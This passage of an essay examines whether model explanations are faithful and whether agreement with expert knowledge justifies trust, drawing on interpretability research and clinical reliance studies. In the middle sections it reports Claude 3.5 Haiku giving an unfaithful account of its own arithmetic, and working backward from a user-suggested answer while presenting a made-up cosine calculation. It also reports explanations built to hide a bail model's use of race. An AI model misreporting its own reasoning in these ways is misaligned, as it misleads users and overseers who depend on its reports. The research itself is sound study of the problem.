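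They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably. This time the formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*. In this formula the force does weaken with distance, but at the wrong rate, and one of the masses is missing. When the distance doubles from 10 to 20, the force drops to a quarter under Newton's law but to about 1/22,000 under this formula.

The researchers conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, and that it has learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one general theory. The formulas alone don't establish this. The same network produced all the predictions in the table, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even if no formula fits well. The five formulas may therefore show only that the predictions follow no simple law.

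The study also doesn't show how the network predicts orbits. Kepler's laws describe orbits without using forces, so a network that had learned them would agree with astronomy and still have to learn about forces from scratch. The results are good evidence that a network can predict orbits without having learned Newton's theory in a form it can apply to a new task, but weaker evidence that its method contradicts physics.

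Similar experiments with the board game Othello support the idea that networks rely on rules of thumb. The networks almost always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes. The incorrect boards often allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently tracked only as much of the board as it needed to choose its next move.

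Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, whose network did recover the law of gravity from orbits. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into it, so some of its agreement with physics came from its designers, as with monotonicity constraints.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it can also produce a description of its own method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares one such description with the method the researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024.

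The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the computation again in this conversation and found the same two paths. The explanation is easy to read and agrees with standard arithmetic, but the model used a different method.

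The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying, and it learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. This training did not require its explanations to match its calculations.

The method the model did use gives the right answer if the last digit is correct and the rough estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Here the estimate was 92 and the last digit was 5, so the answer was 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. An estimate of 89 would have given 85 instead.

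The researchers' own account also has to be faithful. They traced a more readable substitute that imitates the model imperfectly, so they checked their findings by interfering with the original model. The model also used the same memorized fact in a list of academic references, where it had to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number. When they replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the account implies. This result is much stronger evidence than the model's own description.

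In another case, an unfaithful explanation hid a worse method. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to calculate a cosine and multiply it by 5, and told it their own answer was 4. They found that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When they changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match it. With a simple square root, the model calculated the right value whatever answer they suggested.

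### Addition by rotation

A network's method can also be strange but correct. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The networks add numbers by converting them into rotations.

On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Nine hours is 270 degrees and five hours is 150, which makes 420 degrees, or one full turn and another 60. That is where two o'clock is. A network can carry out this addition of angles with standard trigonometric identities. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

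cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of full turns, so the correct hour always gets the highest score.

The scores of neighbouring answers get very close when there are more numbers. With 113 numbers, as in the similar networks of *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), one step is about 3.2 degrees, and an answer off by one still scores 0.998. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the algorithm uses several speeds of rotation. At 30 times the speed, for example, one step becomes 96 degrees, and the same wrong answer scores about −0.1. Adding up the scores across speeds makes the right answer stand out.

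Children don't learn to add this way, but the method provably works for every pair of numbers. A user who rejected the network because its method looked odd would discard a correct algorithm.

Networks don't always learn the same algorithm for this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two, a "Clock" that resembles how people read a clock and a less familiar "Pizza". Two networks could therefore give the same answer to every sum but compute it differently, which contradicts the assumption behind counting matching answers to test faithfulness.

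Something similar may happen in larger models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. This could be compatible with the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition with 10 numbers instead of 12.

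Other learned methods are almost right. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a small network that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carried 1 passes through four more digits. If the digits are random, this happens in about one sum in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums would have about a 4% chance of including such a case, but someone who understood the network's method could test for the failure directly.

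### Wrong, unfamiliar or unfaithful

An expert who reads something she disagrees with, or something she agrees with, could be in any of three situations.

| Example | What people can read | Is it faithful? | How it compares with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on planets | Five formulas | Only as rough summaries of predictions | Contradicts it and is wrong |
| Modular addition | Rotations | Probably, on strong evidence | Unfamiliar but provably correct |
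| 36 + 59, in the model's own description | Carrying the 1 | No | Agrees with it |

The rotations show that a method can differ from the one experts use without contradicting anything they know. Whether it counts as justifiable depends on whether the constraints apply to the answers or to the steps. Adding by rotation satisfies every constraint on the answers, such as that *a* + *b* must equal *b* + *a*, but it would violate a requirement to add digit by digit. In mathematics a proof can settle which kind of constraint matters, but a doctor who finds an unfamiliar step in a diagnosis usually has no proof and has to rely on the slower checks that distinguish a discovery from an artefact.

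The description of carrying is the most likely of the three to go unnoticed, because nothing about it would make an expert suspicious. The answer, 95, is also correct, so tests of the model's predictions, including a partial dependence plot, would not reveal a problem.

A model can also combine methods of different quality in one answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and mildly elevated liver enzymes. The model internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the text did not mention, and suggested asking about disturbed vision, a common sign of it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits the gallbladder problems it had also represented.

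A doctor would recognize most of this reasoning. But the researchers noticed the model tends to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, it sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but they could not tell whether it was really comparing the possible diagnoses. Calling the whole answer justified or unjustified would hide these differences in soundness.

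### How much of a large model can people read?

These examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone who wants to compare how the model reached a particular answer with medical knowledge may therefore have no readable account to work from.

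*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses a method that needs fewer resources. For every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that on average makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at each layer, or stage, of the network. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reaches the top of the list first, then 42 and finally 49, the order in which a person would calculate them.

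The researchers tested whether the model uses these patterns by swapping one for another. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the list, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

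But the readable patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's internal activity, and about 25 are active at a time. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unintelligible. The 10% figure doesn't measure how much the model's abilities depend on the patterns, which varies by task. Suppressing them strongly enough reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to near zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, does not involve them.

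A word on the list may also have no effect on the model's answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, even though "Spanish" had also been on the list for that task. So an expert who sees a sensible medical term on such a list can't conclude that the answer depends on it.

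A list of words is also difficult to compare with domain knowledge because it doesn't show how the words are related. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be active together without revealing how the model connects them. If "asthma" and "death" were on the list for a pneumonia patient, a doctor couldn't tell whether the model treats asthma as raising or lowering the risk, which she needs to know to check the old rule. Other methods translate a model's internal activity into whole sentences, which could state the direction of the effect. However, these methods are more likely to produce statements that the activity doesn't support, so the doctor would again have to check whether the explanation is faithful.

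## Does agreement with domain knowledge justify trust?

A doctor who asks whether an explanation is faithful is usually deciding whether to act on the model's predictions. If the explanation is faithful and matches what she knows about the disease, she will probably trust the model more. To judge whether she should, we have to separate three things that people often call trust.

Trust is an attitude, a user's confidence that a model's predictions are good, while reliance is behaviour, how far the user follows them. Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, note that a heavy workload can make people rely on a machine even when they trust it little. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and depends on how well people would do if they relied on it for a particular purpose. The pneumonia model from the invented hospital is trustworthy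 for an insurer who wants to forecast deaths, but not for a doctor deciding whom to send home.

A doctor can rely on a model too much, by accepting a wrong prediction, or too little, by ignoring a right one. A study can therefore show that explanations increase trust without showing that they improve decisions. In their *Authors' Reply* (2026) to critics of an "empathic" clinical system, Bae, Zhang and colleagues concede that they compared ways of delivering explanations and did not test whether people relied on the system appropriately. They agree with the critics that empathic communication shouldn't make people accept the system's advice indiscriminately.

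### Agreement as evidence

The best argument for trusting a model that agrees with experts is that expert knowledge can cover situations that testing doesn't. A hospital can test a model only on patients it already has records for, but it will use the model on other patients, perhaps after treatments have changed. Medical knowledge comes from many hospitals and from experiments, so it covers some of these new situations. A model that has learned relationships doctors know to be real should keep working wherever those relationships hold, while one that relies on a quirk of the local records will fail when the quirk disappears.

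In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) gives the example of several networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. A later study found that many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist would know that none of these is a sign of infection without testing the networks on another hospital's images.

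To see how much agreement can add, suppose a model has a 60% chance of working at a second hospital. Suppose also that 90% of the models that would work there satisfy all the doctors' constraints, compared with 30% of those that would fail. If this model satisfies them, its chance of working rises to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%.

Agreement with doctors justifies more trust in a model only if bad models disagree with doctors more often than good ones do. If the doctors check only that risk rises with age, almost every model will pass, so passing is very weak evidence that a model is good. The doctors also have to be right about the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. If they are wrong, as the textbooks were about beta-blockers, the models that disagree with them may be the ones that would work.

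Agreement must also arise without being enforced in training. If the training program enforced the constraints, good and bad models will all satisfy them, so agreement leaves the 60% unchanged. Correct constraints may justify starting from a higher figure, but seeing the finished model agree with the doctors does not raise it further.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a recent trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI tool that gave its opinion either before or after seeing theirs. In a subset of 58 cases, the tool's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it went second. Yet 97% of the clinicians who gave their opinion first said the tool's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from hearing their own opinion repeated.

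### How people use models they can read

If readability helps people notice when a model is wrong, it should help them judge when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of a flat and gave each a fixed weight. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, while others saw only a black box.

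People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, their reported confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. In three of the experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. This difference did not appear in the other experiment, where people made their own estimates before learning anything about the model. It also disappeared when a message warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think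 the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself.

Readability can still help people find mistakes. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom flat by reading the formula, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Reading the model helped them look for its weaknesses in advance, but it seems to have hindered people who were pricing one flat after another. A hospital might therefore do better to have a few people study the model closely and to show its doctors only a warning when a patient is unusual.

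Professional reviewers can also miss many problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for six common problems in a model of people's incomes. Some participants had the curves of a GAM and others had SHAP values. For one problem, the researchers imitated a careless way of filling in missing values by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This made predicted income jump at 38, but only four participants were suspicious. Another noticed the jump and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

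Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment. People with more machine learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

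One participant approved of a model because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, who are more likely to inherit assets. If the model had predicted lower incomes, the participant could have explained that too, by pointing out that many widowed people are retired. A reviewer who can explain any curve will agree with good and bad models equally often, so her agreement is no evidence that a model is good. The doctors also explained the asthma effect after seeing it, but the hospital could check their explanation against its records.

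The people who supply an explanation can also choose what it mentions. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The students mostly wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a set of rules that did the opposite, and three explanations of it. Each explanation matched the rules' predictions in 97 to 99% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the rules or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

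| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the first and last rows is probably too wide to be due to chance.

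An explanation can leave out race and still match the predictions of a model that uses it, because other facts may reveal a defendant's race. Suppose a model treats Black and white defendants differently, and all the defendants in one district are Black while all those in another are white. An explanation that mentions the district instead of race will match every prediction. The students' view of race was mostly a norm about fair treatment, and the explanation followed that norm even though the model did not. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of each race, and only one of them trusted the model.

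### Newer evidence on reliance

Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which dermatologists made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and stayed wrong in the other 1,245. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and switched to a wrong one in the other 82.

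A model's agreement with a doctor's knowledge can help her decide whether to use it at all. But if she then follows the model only when it agrees with her about each patient, she will make the same decisions she would have made without it.

Explanations seem to increase reliance more than they improve people's ability to spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%), but rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). Explanations still produced a small improvement overall. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in clinical studies, where almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites an experiment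 on skin diseases in which explanations made laypeople more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

Experience doesn't fully protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that a biased AI with explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations didn't help them recognize the bias. Much of that loss may have come from the biased predictions rather than the explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in nine of ten studies. In ten of 11 studies, clinicians' general attitude to AI, which is unrelated to what a particular model has learned, influenced whether they accepted its recommendations.

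Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found more encouraging results in 11 of 57 studies, where clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one, explanations helped clinicians overall to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also found signs of over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

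Most of this research seems to vary whether people see an explanation, not whether the explanation agrees with medical knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement. Interviews suggest that agreement makes clinicians trust a system. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites a study of a psychiatric tool that doctors felt comfortable using, partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor who treats newborns preferred one type of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

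### Inspecting only what looks wrong

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, leads an expert reviewing a model to investigate the relationships that look wrong and accept those that look right. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, likewise said they might open the explanation for a single prediction if it differed from their own impression of the patient, but probably wouldn't bother if the two matched.

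Checking only the relationships that look wrong is a reasonable way to save time if those are more likely to be wrong. But it will miss every relationship that looks right for a reason other than the one experts assume. Suppose a hospital rarely sends pneumonia patients over 85 to intensive care, and 30% of them die, compared with 15% of patients aged 75 to 84. With the same care as the younger group, only 20% of the older patients would have died. The model's risk curve rises with age, as any doctor would expect, so nobody asks why. But the hospital's policy accounts for ten of the 15 percentage points between the two groups. If doctors elsewhere use the model to decide who is too ill to benefit from intensive care, they may refuse it to patients it would have saved, and those patients' deaths will then appear to confirm the curve.

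We shouldn't expect expertise to solve this problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) cites research that found clinicians are sometimes as prone to confirmation bias as everyone else.

Before looking at the model, a reviewer can write down the direction and approximate size of each effect she expects. A curve that rises three times as steeply as she predicted will then stand out. She can also pick a few plausible curves at random and trace them back to the data as carefully as she would the odd ones.

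To estimate how many faults she has missed, she can ask a colleague to plant some errors in the model. Suppose she finds five real faults, and finds planted errors at the same rate as the participants in the income study, who found 2.5 problems out of six. If the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the model has about 5 ÷ (2.5/6) = 12 real faults, and she has missed about seven. The colleague should include some errors that look right, or she will underestimate how many faults she has missed.

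### Performance without agreement

Cynthia Rudin, who led the work on credit models described earlier, argues that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions. Such models can also respect the structure of the domain, for example through monotonicity constraints. An explanation added to a black box may misrepresent it, as the bail study shows. If a readable model ignores the seriousness of the current charge, a judge can see this and consider the seriousness separately. Rudin adds that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when records consist of meaningful inputs, so using a black box may add risk for little benefit.

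The opposing view, which Grote calls reliabilism and attributes to London and to Durán and Jongsma, is that a model with proven reliability and clinical benefit needs no further justification. Medicine already treats some drugs this way. Doctors prescribe them because trials have shown that they help, although nobody fully understands how they work. Some doctors find it natural to judge models by the same standard. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues analysed interviews with 38 patients, nurse coordinators and physicians about a planned tool for predicting survival with an implanted heart pump, and found that physicians and patients mainly based their trust on accuracy and validation. One physician put little emphasis on how the tool reached its estimates, saying that "if it works well then it works well". But many interviewees also wanted to know which inputs mattered, and physicians particularly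 wanted this when an estimate conflicted with their own judgment.

The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but it requires more evidence than most models have. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. The equivalent for a model is a trial of the decisions that people make with it, whereas a test on held-out records only compares its predictions with what happened under the old decisions. The pneumonia model from the invented hospital would pass the test on held-out records, but it would fail a trial in which doctors used it to decide whom to send home.

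Grote's own objection is that a model's performance carries over to new places less reliably than the result of a drug trial. A new camera, different labels or a different mix of patients can spoil a model's predictions. He prefers networks with some readable parts built in, but he doesn't think transparency guarantees that a model will work elsewhere, or that it is strictly necessary. Larger and more varied training data could in principle make a model work in new places, although medical datasets are usually small and privacy rules make them hard to share.

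Rudin's position also has a weakness. A constraint guarantees only what someone wrote into it, which may be too weak, as in the asthma example, or wrong, as with beta-blockers. A constrained model therefore also needs a trial.

For low-stakes uses, reliabilism seems clearly right. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, and developers can soon tell from users' reactions whether the program works. Paying experts to check that its reasons make sense would usually be a waste of money, and Rudin doesn't ask for it, since her argument concerns high-stakes decisions. A review that costs 10,000 euros and lowers the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2% pays for itself only if such a failure would cost more than about 333,000 euros.

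For high-stakes uses, the answer depends on how well the tests cover the intended use. If a model makes no fatal mistakes in 300 patients, its true rate of fatal mistakes could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would make none in 300 patients about 5% of the time. Agreement with domain knowledge is most valuable when mistakes are deadly and tests are few. If a hospital can run a large trial and its patients and equipment stay much the same, the trial results should count for more than the experts' approval of the curves.

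### Reviewing four models

Suppose a hospital has to review four models for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home, and all four predict deaths equally well in its own records.

If a model is readable and agrees with the doctors, the reviewer can conclude that none of the relationships she has checked is obviously wrong. She still needs to find out whether the developers imposed the agreement, whether the effects are the right size and whether treatment explains any of them. If the developers didn't impose it and her checks were demanding, the agreement is some evidence that the model will also work elsewhere.

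When a relationship in a readable model contradicts what doctors believe, the hospital has a specific question to investigate. The cause could be the data, the hospital's treatment or the doctors' beliefs. Until the hospital knows which, it shouldn't use the model for decisions that depend on the disputed relationship. It may still be able to correct that part of the model or use the model for something else, such as forecasting deaths.

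If an unreadable model agrees with domain knowledge, she knows only that its predictions satisfy the constraints somebody thought to test. This gives her some reason to trust the model if there were many constraints and bad models would usually violate them. But the model may have learned an effect like the asthma one that nobody thought to test for, and a reassuring explanation won't rule this out unless she has evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

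If an unreadable model disagrees, she is in the same position as the pneumonia team in the 1990s, who worried about what else their network had learned. She can train a readable model on the same records to see whether the disputed pattern is in the data, but she still won't know how the unreadable model produces it. The hospital could still justify using the unreadable model if a trial showed that patients did better with it, but it would first need good reason to believe that the trial was safe.
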